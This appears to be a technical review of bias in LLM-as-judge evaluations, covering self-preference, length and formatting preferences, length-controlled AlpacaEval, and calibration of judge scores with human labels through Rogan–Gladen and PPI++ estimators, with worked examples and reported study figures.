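Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker model answers 60% correctly, including 4% that the judge gets wrong, so both are wrong on 16%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the weaker model gains 9.6 points and loses 4, so the judge overrates it by 5.6 points. A stronger model answers 88% correctly, including 12% that the judge gets wrong. At the same rate of agreement, it gains 4.8 points and loses 12, so the judge underrates it by 7.2 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and judges often overrated weaker models from their own provider the most.

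On this set of questions, agreement on wrong answers was only 2 points higher for models from the same company, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. In the example, that would add about 0.3 points to the weaker model's score. Closely related models can be much more alike, though. Two Llama models, one of which added vision to a similar text model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which would add another 5.9 points in the example. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

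A judge that reads an answer's reasoning can sometimes notice a mistake it would have made itself, so these figures probably overstate the effect for ordinary judges. But when a model judges its own wrong answers, they all contain mistakes it makes itself, which gives it an advantage over other models even if it ignores who wrote each answer. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve and 50% of wrong answers to questions it can't. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it can't solve, so its specificity on them is 0.5. If half of a rival's wrong answers are to questions the judge can solve, its specificity on the rival's answers is 0.7. In the earlier example, these rates put the worse model first. Roytburg and colleagues' control deliberately removes this advantage by using two wrong answers to the same question, but a developer comparing the models would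 still have to correct for it.

A model from a different company can gain the same kind of advantage by training on a judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured "student" models trained on text those judges had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for certain kinds of question, and harder to detect on subjective questions. Developers do not always disclose the sources of their training data, so someone comparing two models may not know that one of them was trained on the judge's outputs.

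### A judge from another family, or a panel of judges

A common precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the evaluated models. This removes self-preference and any bias towards the judge's known family, but the judge may still favour some of the models over others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 39 evaluated models with nine judges and found that, for every judge, scores rose with the similarity between the model's errors and the judge's. An outside judge could therefore shift the advantage to the evaluated model whose errors are most like the judge's. None of the studies described here uses human labels to test whether switching to an outside judge reduces the difference in bias between two models.

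A panel reduces each judge's influence. If one judge in five adds 0.02 to the scores of its own answers, the panel's average for those answers rises by 0.004. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the nine other judges put GPT-4o 24 points ahead of GLM-4-Flash. Including each model's rating of itself as one vote in ten would reduce the lead to about 21 points, so these two models' large self-ratings would distort the comparison only slightly.

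Leaving out each judge's scores for its own answers would remove this error but could introduce another. Different judges would then score different models, so differences in leniency would no longer cancel. Suppose models A and B are both on a panel of five judges and write equally good answers. The only difference between them is that A scores every answer one point lower than B does on a ten-point scale. A's harsh scores would lower B's average but not its own, so A's average would be 0.25 points higher than B's.

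Panels can't remove a bias that most of their members share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier evidence that panels of smaller judges from different vendors can reduce bias, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that strong judges from different companies are less independent than they seem. If the judges make the same mistakes, a panel will favour models that also make them and penalise a model that is right where most of the judges are wrong.

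Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the panel's consensus. On 100 new prompts with human labels, the judges' average correlation with the human ranking of the models rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Self-ratings had ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it, and after the adjustment they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The higher correlation is good evidence that the judges' individual biases had been distorting their rankings. The narrower range is weaker evidence, because the network was trained to make the judges agree and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

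Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose using human labels to estimate self-preference and family bias by regression, then subtracting those estimates from the judge's scores for new answers that resemble the labelled ones. This corrects only for relationships between models that the developer knows about. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's verdicts on each evaluated model against the truth, which would also reveal an advantage from shared mistakes or undisclosed training data.

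## Length and style preferences that help some models more than others

A judge that likes long answers can favour one model over another even if it ignores which model wrote them. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 points to a score for every 100 extra words, and people give no credit for length. Model A averages 450 words per answer and model B averages 200, so length gives A a 0.05-point advantage with the judge. If people score B 0.03 points higher on average, the judge will still score A 0.02 points higher.

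This judge rewards length at the same rate for both models, so its bias differs between them only because one writes longer answers. A developer could measure that rate on any model's answers and then subtract the effect of length from every score.

The judge's bonus for extra words can also depend on the model. Suppose A and B both average 450 words, but the judge gives 0.03 per 100 extra words for A's explanations and only 0.01 for B's repetition. Compared with 200-word answers, A gains 0.075 and B gains 0.025. Correcting both at the average rate of 0.02 subtracts 0.05 from each, so A keeps its unearned lead of 0.05.

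Judges respond differently to different kinds of length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with the same content, and it chose the more elaborate one every time, but it marked answers down for obvious padding. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 evaluation of bias remedies (not the 2024 study of the same title described earlier), compared answers with padded versions of themselves. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference, while Claude slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). When the shorter answer was truncated, those four judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that prefers complete answers can therefore appear to prefer long ones.

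Some judges even prefer short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during another model's training, on school mathematics problems with known solutions. DeBERTa picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was the verbose one and 50% of the time when it was the concise one. An AllenAI model based on Llama 8B picked the correct answer 56% of the time when it was verbose and 81% when it was concise. Replacing DeBERTa with the AllenAI model as judge would shift the advantage from wordy models to terse ones.

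The effect of a preference also depends on how evenly matched the answers are. If length adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a judge picks an answer, it raises a 50% chance of winning to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of judges for spoken answers, found that every judge significantly preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. The ranking of models still held up, with a rank correlation above 0.9, because such ties made up only about 20% of the data and the preference didn't favour particular models.

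### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was a popular leaderboard on which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known correction for length, showed that a model could easily raise its win rate by writing more. Asking the baseline model itself for concise answers lowered its win rate from 50.0% to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

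They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability that the judge prefers model m = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The first term compares the general strength of model m with that of the baseline b. The second term contains φ_m, the judge's reward for length, and a tanh function that levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The third term accounts for prompts (x) that are harder or easier for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

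With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed versions. The correction also changed the order of some models. A fine-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were almost twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, had led Claude by 34.9% to 29.0%, but Claude led by 40.4% to 30.0% after the correction. Across 38 models, the correlation with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

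Because φ_m is fitted separately for each model, the method can account for a judge that rewards one model's extra words more than another's. It estimates φ_m from how the judge's verdicts on that model vary with length from prompt to prompt. This assumes that, once the prompt term is accounted for, a model's longer answers are not also its better ones. If a model writes far more than the baseline on every prompt, the tanh term hardly varies, and the regression cannot easily separate a reward for length from the model's general strength. Dubois and colleagues add a penalty that keeps φ_m small, so the fit would tend to attribute such a reward to the model's strength.

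The penalty is meant to stop a form of cheating in which most answers are cut very short. In a test of this, GPT-4's answers were cut to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression without the penalty attributed the losses to short length and gave 25.9%. Adding the penalty lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

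Dubois and colleagues suggest adding other features, such as the presence of lists, to the same regression. A later method, AdapAlpaca, changes the comparison instead of adjusting the scores afterwards. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), it matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer under test, which reduces the need to predict the judge's verdicts on answers of a different length.

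### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

Many developers rank answers with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a quality score and predicts the judge's choice from the difference between two scores. A natural way to handle length is to add a term for it. Xu and colleagues write the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer, a, to the second, b, as

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

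where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length or another feature of its presentation, c is the judge's reward for that feature, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Different values of θ and c can fit the verdicts equally well. Suppose a judge chooses a long answer over a short one 73% of the time after averaging over order, which is a log-odds of 1. The answers may be equally good, with the judge giving a bonus of 1 for length, or the long answer may be better by 1, with no bonus. In general, adding δ·x to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. We can therefore estimate only the apparent quality, θ + cx, and κ from the comparisons.

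More data does not help. Xu and colleagues checked 48 sets of real verdicts and found that changing c never worsened the best possible fit, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. They acknowledge that the mathematics is familiar in psychometrics, where researchers have long separated examiners' habits from candidates' ability. They criticize developers of LLM judges for reporting "debiased" scores as if the data had determined them.

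Software will still return a value for c, because a Bayesian model starts from prior assumptions about θ and c. With the usual ones, the estimate is

c = λN·Cov(apparent quality, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

for N answers, where λ and τ set how strongly the priors pull quality and c towards zero. With many answers this is close to the slope of apparent quality on length. The model therefore treats nearly everything that goes with length as bias. If good answers also tend to be longer, it subtracts real quality. In simulations, the correction stopped helping and began to do harm once the correlation between true quality and length passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the judge's preference and the number of answers.

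The proof applies when every answer has its own quality score and one fixed length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval avoids the exact ambiguity by giving each model a single strength across 805 prompts. The method works only because it assumes that a model's quality doesn't vary with the length of its answers. Judge verdicts can't show whether that assumption holds either.

### Trusted anchors and paired renderings

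One of the two ways Xu and colleagues propose to supply the missing information is to use trusted anchors, a small set of comparisons whose right answers the developer knows. The developer applies the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does.

They tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, drawing the anchors 100 times for each. With five anchors, the rule wrongly turned the correction on in 2 of 6,000 decisions, and with ten or more it never did. Because there were only 60 independent sets, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many useful corrections, turning them on only 59% of the time even with 40 anchors.

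Forty anchors from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own verdicts on one set of answers. A developer can reuse them for later sets from the same kind of task. Human labels cost more but are safer, because anchors from an LLM may reflect the preference being tested.

Paired renderings need no labels. The developer writes a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and has the judge compare them. Both versions have the same quality θ, which cancels, so the log-odds of choosing the elaborate version are c + κ when it comes first and c − κ when it comes second, and their average is c. If the judge picks the elaborate version 85% of the time when it comes first and 57% when it comes second, the log-odds are about 1.7 and 0.3, so c is about 1.0.

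In tests on four judges, the evidence about c grew from 10.8 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) with 8 paired contents to 172.7 nats with 40. Analysing the same verdicts without linking the two versions gave exactly zero evidence about c.

Anchors show whether a correction improves the ranking, but not how much the judge rewards length. Paired renderings measure that reward, but only for the kind of elaboration the developer wrote, and they assume that people would give no credit for it. Xu and colleagues, for example, used authoritative-sounding clauses with no content. If one evaluated model lengthens its answers with examples and another with repetition, the bonus for either model may differ from the bonus for these clauses. Rendering each model's own answers at two lengths would give a closer estimate, provided the rewriting doesn't change their quality.

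### Whether strong judges still favour long answers

Xu and colleagues compared fifteen judges on sets of 30 short texts, mostly about the Moon. Each text contained six statements, and in about half the texts, every statement also had an empty clause. The judges had to compare texts to identify the five with no false statements. An answer key, rather than human labels, determined which texts those were. The table lists a selection of the judges and the share of those five texts that each found.

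| Judge | Estimated c | Share found, uncorrected | Share found, corrected | Sets of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 3 |

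Correction improved the results of five cheap judges by 0.20 to 0.32, although only the gains for Llama and Qwen were individually statistically significant. The correction's assumption held by design here, because Xu and colleagues had assigned the extra clauses independently of quality. A simpler method did equally well. It subtracts the part of each score that a regression on length predicts.

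Xu and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. They acknowledge that their evidence for most of the frontier judges comes from only one to three sets of texts. A perfect score also shows only that empty clauses never outweighed a false statement about the Moon, which is little evidence of how a judge would choose between two accurate answers. Taken at face value, Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient of 0.46 means that it would choose the more elaborate of two equally good texts 61% of the time, though Xu and colleagues advise using the coefficients only to compare judges.

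Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reached a less reassuring conclusion with a test called JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of answers for which people had stated a preference. To test length, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash shorten the preferred answer and lengthen the other. To test formatting, they had it make the preferred answer plainer and the other more attractive. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and they kept only those where its verdict still matched the human preference, about 300 for each test. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

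| Judge | Correct verdicts lost, length | Correct verdicts lost, formatting | Net fall in accuracy over 12 kinds of bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 10.3 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 2.1 |

The last column is calculated from Zhou and colleagues' counts of verdicts that changed in each direction. Over all 12 kinds of bias, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, even though the rewriting should have made the task harder. Many of the changes must therefore be noise or unintended effects of the rewriting, so the first two columns are probably too high as measures of bias. The net figures may be too low, because the filter removed any pair that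 misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those pairs were probably the most likely to mislead other strong judges.

The two studies have no judge in common, and the strongest judges in JudgeBiasBench date from 2025, so newer models may simply be better. The tasks also differ. Xu and colleagues asked judges to detect plain factual errors, whereas Zhou and colleagues used people's preferences between ordinary answers. Those answers are often closer in quality, so a judge's preference for length is more likely to decide the verdict. Zhou and colleagues also shortened the better answer when they rewrote it, which may have removed some useful content.

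The measured verbosity bias can depend more on how researchers define it than on which judge they test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias of at most 0.010 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench. The highest value was for GPT-4o-mini, which had always chosen the elaborate version in Xu and colleagues' probes. *Reliability without Validity* used one set of judging instructions and one fixed measure of length difference, and cautions against generalizing from them.

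The results suggest that length and formatting seldom outweigh a clear error in a strong judge's verdict. They don't show that these features are harmless when comparing two models of similar quality, where most answers have no clear errors and developers most need a fair judge.

### People like long answers too

People also prefer longer and better-formatted answers, so only the part of the judge's preference that people don't share counts as bias. Any of these corrections may remove more than that part.

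Suppose the judge still adds 0.02 to a response's score per 100 words, but people add 0.01. Model A's extra 250 words then add 0.05 to its score from the judge and 0.025 to its score from people. Without a correction, the judge overstates A's score relative to B's by 0.025. Removing the whole length effect understates it by the same amount. The right correction removes half of the effect, and a developer can only learn that from human labels.

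Correcting for length brought the AlpacaEval leaderboard closer to human votes, which suggests that the judge had favored longer answers more than the voters did. Dubois and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's creators did not correct for length at first because people showed similar preferences on their data. The models that lost most from the correction were openly available ones tuned on preference data. Dubois and colleagues think the developers of these models may have exploited the judge's preference for longer answers, which may have widened the gap between the judge and the voters.

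On LLMBar, a test with human verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers no more than people did on ordinary pairs. It chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and people chose it 56% of the time. On one set of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time and people chose it 13% of the time. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to human verdicts, raised the judge's agreement with people on that set from 58% to 86% and hardly changed it on the ordinary pairs. The misleading pairs show errors a judge can make, but they don't measure how often it would make them on ordinary answers.

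Correcting for length without labels made the ranking worse on SummEval, a collection of news summaries graded by people. Longer summaries tended to get higher human grades, and the correction cut the share of the best summaries the ranking found from 52% to 43%. The correction also made results slightly worse on Nectar, but the reference there was GPT-4's own ranking, which may be biased toward detail in the same way as other judges.

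Longer answers can also win because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a model's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. Whether the extra information is useful depends on the question, since a reader who asks for the name of a capital city, for example, doesn't need its history.

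A developer can separate the two kinds of preference by showing people the same paired renderings as the judge. If the judge picks the elaborate version 73% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, people share only part of the preference. Human labels on ordinary answers can serve the same purpose, for instance if the developer uses them to correct the judge separately on short and long answers. If the developer believes people also give too much credit for polish, the labels should record something else, such as factual correctness.

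### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

The simplest remedy is to warn the judge in its instructions. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, using answers that display citations, source titles and similar signs of evidence. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 86% of the time on one set of questions, even though the content was the same and it could have declared a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 51% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Adding source labels alone had a much stronger influence than adding words, so extra length did not explain the effect.

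Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations. With the strictest instructions, which specified when to declare a tie, the worse answer no longer won because of its citations. The judges also remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong.

The drawback appeared on pairs in which both answers were correct but only the one without citations gave a complete chain of reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. Claude chose it 72% of the time and DeepSeek 79% when told to put correctness first, and they rated the remaining pairs as ties. Under the strictest instruction, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer fell to between 11% and 15% for Claude and DeepSeek and to 2% for GPT-5.5.

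Such ties can reverse the ranking of two models as well as shrink the gap between them. They remove most of the credit for better reasoning but little of the credit for correct answers, and two models may differ in which of these they do well. Suppose that on 100 prompts, A reasons more completely on 40, B alone is correct on 30, and the other 30 are true ties. People would put A ahead by 10 prompts. A judge that recognizes 15% of A's advantages and 93% of B's, and declares a tie on everything else, would give A 6 wins and B 28.

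Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this loss by calling the judge twice. The first call rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, without the citations, and the second compares the records. Judges then chose the more complete answer at least 96.5% of the time. The procedure costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. Because the first call identifies missing support, it may do part of the judging, and its mistakes carry over to the second.

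### Calibrating judges on rewritten answers

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) applies the idea behind paired renderings to a panel of judges. It proves that agreement within a panel is ambiguous in the same way as a single judge's comparisons. If the judges' scores rise and fall together, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the judges are responding to quality or to a shared preference for something else.

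One method rewrites some of the answers to change their formatting, wordiness or order while trying to preserve their substance. The same judges score both versions, and the changes in score are used to identify which judges, or combinations of judges, react most to presentation. The method reduces the effect of presentation on the scores, then gives more weight to judges whose scores distinguish between answers but change little after rewriting. For example, if wordier rewrites raise one judge's scores by a point and leave another's unchanged, the method shrinks the first judge's scores and gives that judge less weight.

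Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small judges. Compared with the best existing way of combining each panel's scores, it reduced the average error on graded tasks by 7.4% and raised accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks by 2.2 percentage points. On Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.6%. An existing method did slightly better on one dataset, about offensive comments.

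The method reduces sensitivity to presentation but doesn't remove it. When rewriting added attractive formatting to an answer, the panel's score changed by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.42 under the best alternative. Shin and Sala measured errors on individual answers but didn't measure whether the remaining sensitivity favoured one evaluated model over another.

Each kind of rewriting used 32 pairs of answers, though eight pairs gave most of the benefit on graded tasks. Every judge on the panel must score the extra versions, and a model must write any that a simple rule can't produce. Making the pairs requires no labels, but Shin and Sala used a labelled validation set to choose the kinds of rewriting and set the strength of the correction. Without those labels, a developer would have to guess which changes in presentation people consider irrelevant.

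## Why labels from one model may not correct another's scores

Corrections for length or formatting remove only the preferences that a developer thinks to look for. Human labels can correct a judge's total error, whatever its causes, but they are expensive. A developer comparing ten models may therefore want to use labels on one model's answers to correct the scores of all ten, which is called shared calibration. Model-specific calibration instead corrects each model's scores with labels on that model's own answers.

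The argument for model-specific calibration runs as follows:

1. To correct a model's judge score, the developer must know the judge's error on that model's answers.
2. This error may differ from the judge's error on other models' answers.
3. Judge scores alone do not reveal whether it differs.
4. The developer therefore needs human labels on that model's answers, unless there is a good reason to assume that the error is the same.

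A model's judge score is its true accuracy plus the judge's bias, so another model's labels help correct that score only if the judge's errors on the two models are related in a known way.

The developer can't work out the bias from the judge's scores either, because a score depends on three unknowns: the model's accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If a model scores 0.74 and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, the model's true accuracy is 0.73 if the judge's specificity is 0.7, but only 0.60 if it is 0.5. Another million judge scores would measure the 0.74 more precisely but wouldn't show which specificity is correct. Paired renderings need no labels, but they can reveal only the part of the bias caused by the feature that the developer rewrote.

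Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether the error differs between models. Researchers noticed this possibility before LLM judges became common. In 2022, von Däniken and colleagues found that BLEURT, a trained metric for machine translation, had different error rates on three translation systems. Their theory treated a metric's error rates as fixed, but they wrote that in practice the rates must be estimated separately for each system. They did this in their experiments, using 527 human-labelled translations from each of seven systems. They called the finding preliminary and asked for further study. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* points out that a method published in 2018 by Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang avoids the problem because it uses human and metric scores from only one system.

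That paper also tested pooling the labels from every system. It used 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems and XCOMET, the metric that had agreed best with human ratings in a 2023 competition. Experts had rated 1,177 translations from each system by subtracting points for errors. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst. The systems' true average ratings ranged only from −2.1 to −6.6, but a single conversion from metric score to human rating, fitted to all the systems together, overrated the worst system by 2.0 points and underrated the best by 0.8. This put the best system in second place and raised the worst from 15th to 12th.

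Part of this error would arise even if XCOMET treated every system alike. A mediocre score for a strong system is probably too low, while the same score for a weak system is more likely to be accurate, so the score should predict a higher human rating for the strong system. The experiment shows that a pooled conversion can be wrong for individual systems, but it doesn't clearly show that XCOMET scores equally good translations differently depending on the system.

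### The case for reusing labels

Lee and colleagues show that reuse is valid when the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. The judge then has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator works even if the models differ in accuracy. In the earlier example, model A has a true accuracy of 0.70, and labels on its answers give a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If the same rates hold for model B, which has a true accuracy of 0.60, B's expected judge score is 0.66. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60, which is B's true accuracy.

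Lee and colleagues consider this assumption mild because developers normally give the judge the same instructions for labelled and unlabelled answers. It also suits the many developers who collect human labels once and then keep receiving new batches of answers to evaluate.

If the assumption holds, the saving can be very large. Suppose people label 200 of A's answers and the judge scores 10,000 answers from each model. Shared calibration then estimates A's lead over B as 0.10, give or take 0.03. Matching that precision with model-specific PPI++ would take about 1,300 labels on each model, or 2,600 instead of 200. Shared calibration needs so few because the specificity term cancels when the developer subtracts one model's estimate from the other's:

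estimated gap = (judge score for A − judge score for B) / J

Only J has to come from the labels, and an error of 10% in J changes a lead of 0.10 by only about 0.01.

But giving the judge the same instructions doesn't make the models' answers alike. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may affect verdicts, and suggest, for example, measuring the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers. This would help with differences the developer can see and measure, but not if one model's wrong answers are harder to detect because they are mostly to questions the judge can't solve itself.

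Reuse can also work when error rates differ, if the differences happen to cancel. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) considers learning a conversion from judge scores to predicted labels on one set of answers, then applying it to a new model. The predictions have the right average for the new model if and only if its mean residual (label minus prediction) is zero. Equal error rates do not guarantee this when the models differ in accuracy. In the example above, a conversion learned on A's answers would estimate B's accuracy as 0.66 instead of 0.60. Checking whether the mean residual is zero requires some labels on the new model's answers.

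### How far borrowed error rates can mislead

Fiedler derived the error that shared calibration introduces when the rates differ. Suppose a developer corrects model A's score with rates measured on model B's answers. The judge's expected score for A is (1 − q0 of A) + J_A·θ_A. Putting that score into the Rogan–Gladen formula with B's rates gives

estimate for A = (θ_A·J_A + q0 of B − q0 of A) / J_B

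Subtracting the true accuracy θ_A leaves the bias:

bias = (θ_A·ΔJ − Δq0) / J_B

Each Δ is A's value minus B's. Since J is q0 + q1 − 1, the same result can be written as

bias = (θ_A·Δq1 − (1 − θ_A)·Δq0) / J_B

The numerator is the extra score A receives because the judge treats its answers differently from B's. The judge accepts more of A's correct answers if Δq1 is positive, and fewer of A's incorrect answers if Δq0 is positive. Dividing by J_B enlarges this extra score, especially when the judge is weak.

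In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the judge's specificity was 0.7 on A's answers but only 0.5 on B's, so B scored 0.74 and A scored 0.72. Suppose the developer has labels only for A and uses them to correct B, so that A and B swap places in the formula. B's corrected accuracy is (0.74 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.733, which is hardly closer to its true accuracy of 0.60 than the raw 0.74 was. A's corrected accuracy is exactly 0.70. The correction therefore increases the worse model's apparent lead from 0.02 to 0.033.

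If the labels came from B's answers instead of A's, the corrected accuracies would be 0.55 for A and 0.60 for B, increasing B's false lead to 0.05. Pooling labels from both models to get a single J would not fix the ranking, because shared calibration divides the raw gap by J, and dividing by a positive number never changes which model is ahead. Shared calibration can undo the shrinkage of the gap caused by a judge that errs equally on both models.

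With 200 labels on A and 10,000 judge scores for each model, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from about 0.012 to 0.055. The interval reflects uncertainty about the value of J, but not about whether A's J applies to B. A reader would therefore see a statistically significant lead for the worse model, apparently backed by human labels.

If people instead labelled 100 answers from each model, PPI++ would estimate A's lead at 0.10 on average, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.21. This interval is five times as wide and often wouldn't show which model is better. With 200 labels on each model, the interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.18.

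### Why PPI++ with shared labels becomes Rogan–Gladen

PPI++ usually gives narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen, so a developer might hope to use it with shared labels. Applied to B with labels on A's answers, the formula is

estimate for B = mean human label for A + λ × (mean judge score for B − mean judge score for A)

In ordinary PPI++, both judge scores come from the same model's answers. Their expected difference is zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and the developer can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval.

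With shared labels, the term in brackets must account for the whole difference in accuracy between the models. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, the expected difference in judge scores is J·(θ_B − θ_A). The estimate is correct only if λ times this difference equals θ_B − θ_A, so λ must be 1/J.

In the example with equal error rates, A's mean label is 0.70 and the judge scores are 0.72 for A and 0.66 for B. Plain PPI, with λ = 1, estimates B's mean as 0.64. The λ of 0.61 that was best for A alone gives 0.66. Only λ = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, gives the correct 0.60. Plain PPI with A's labels can therefore give a wrong estimate for B even when the judge has the same error rates on both models.

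Fiedler shows that this choice of λ turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen. Within A's labelled answers, the mean label equals (mean judge score for A + q0 − 1) / J, because q0 and J come from those same answers. Substituting this for the mean label makes A's judge score cancel, leaving

estimate for B = (mean judge score for B + q0 − 1) / J

Chen and colleagues found PPI++ to be more precise than Rogan–Gladen, but that advantage requires labels on the model being evaluated.

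A judge with the same error rates for both models shrinks the gap between them by a factor of J, so any method that recovers the gap from judge scores and shared error rates must divide by J. Dividing by J also magnifies sampling noise and any difference in how the judge treats the two models.

### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated comparisons in which model B was 5 points more accurate than model A and, for each model, the judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity. In one series, J for A varied and J for B was always 0.05 higher. Intervals from shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely even when the judge was moderately good, and they contained it less often as J fell.

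When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the bias formula simplifies to ΔJ·(θ − ½)/J. Suppose B's true accuracy is 0.75, J is 0.3 for A, and the developer corrects B's score with A's labels. If J is only 0.05 higher for B, the correction adds about 0.04 to B's estimate, nearly doubling its 0.05 lead over A.

In the other series, J for A was 0.3 and J for B ranged from 0.3 upwards. When the two were equal, there was no bias for shared calibration to magnify, and the raw scores did badly because they shrank the gap to 0.015. Shared calibration became worse as the difference in J grew, and at a difference of 0.3 it had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw scores.

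Model-specific PPI++ kept coverage close to 95% in the first series and remained fairly stable in the second. Rogan–Gladen with each model's own labels avoided much of the bias but had wide intervals. The simulations favoured model-specific methods, as Fiedler acknowledges, because the labelled and unlabelled answers always came from the same distribution. The simulations also gave the better model the higher J, so when accuracies were above one half, sharing labels exaggerated a real lead instead of reversing it.

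### Two models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler also compared the methods on the MMLU-Pro answers described earlier, which Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave in four subjects. The judges were again Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set, and the true score was each model's accuracy on the other two thirds. All labels came from the exam's answer key, not from people.

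Shared calibration used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one without labels. The version of PPI++ shown here used the same total number of labels, split evenly between the two models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Model-specific PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
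| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.083 to +0.060) |
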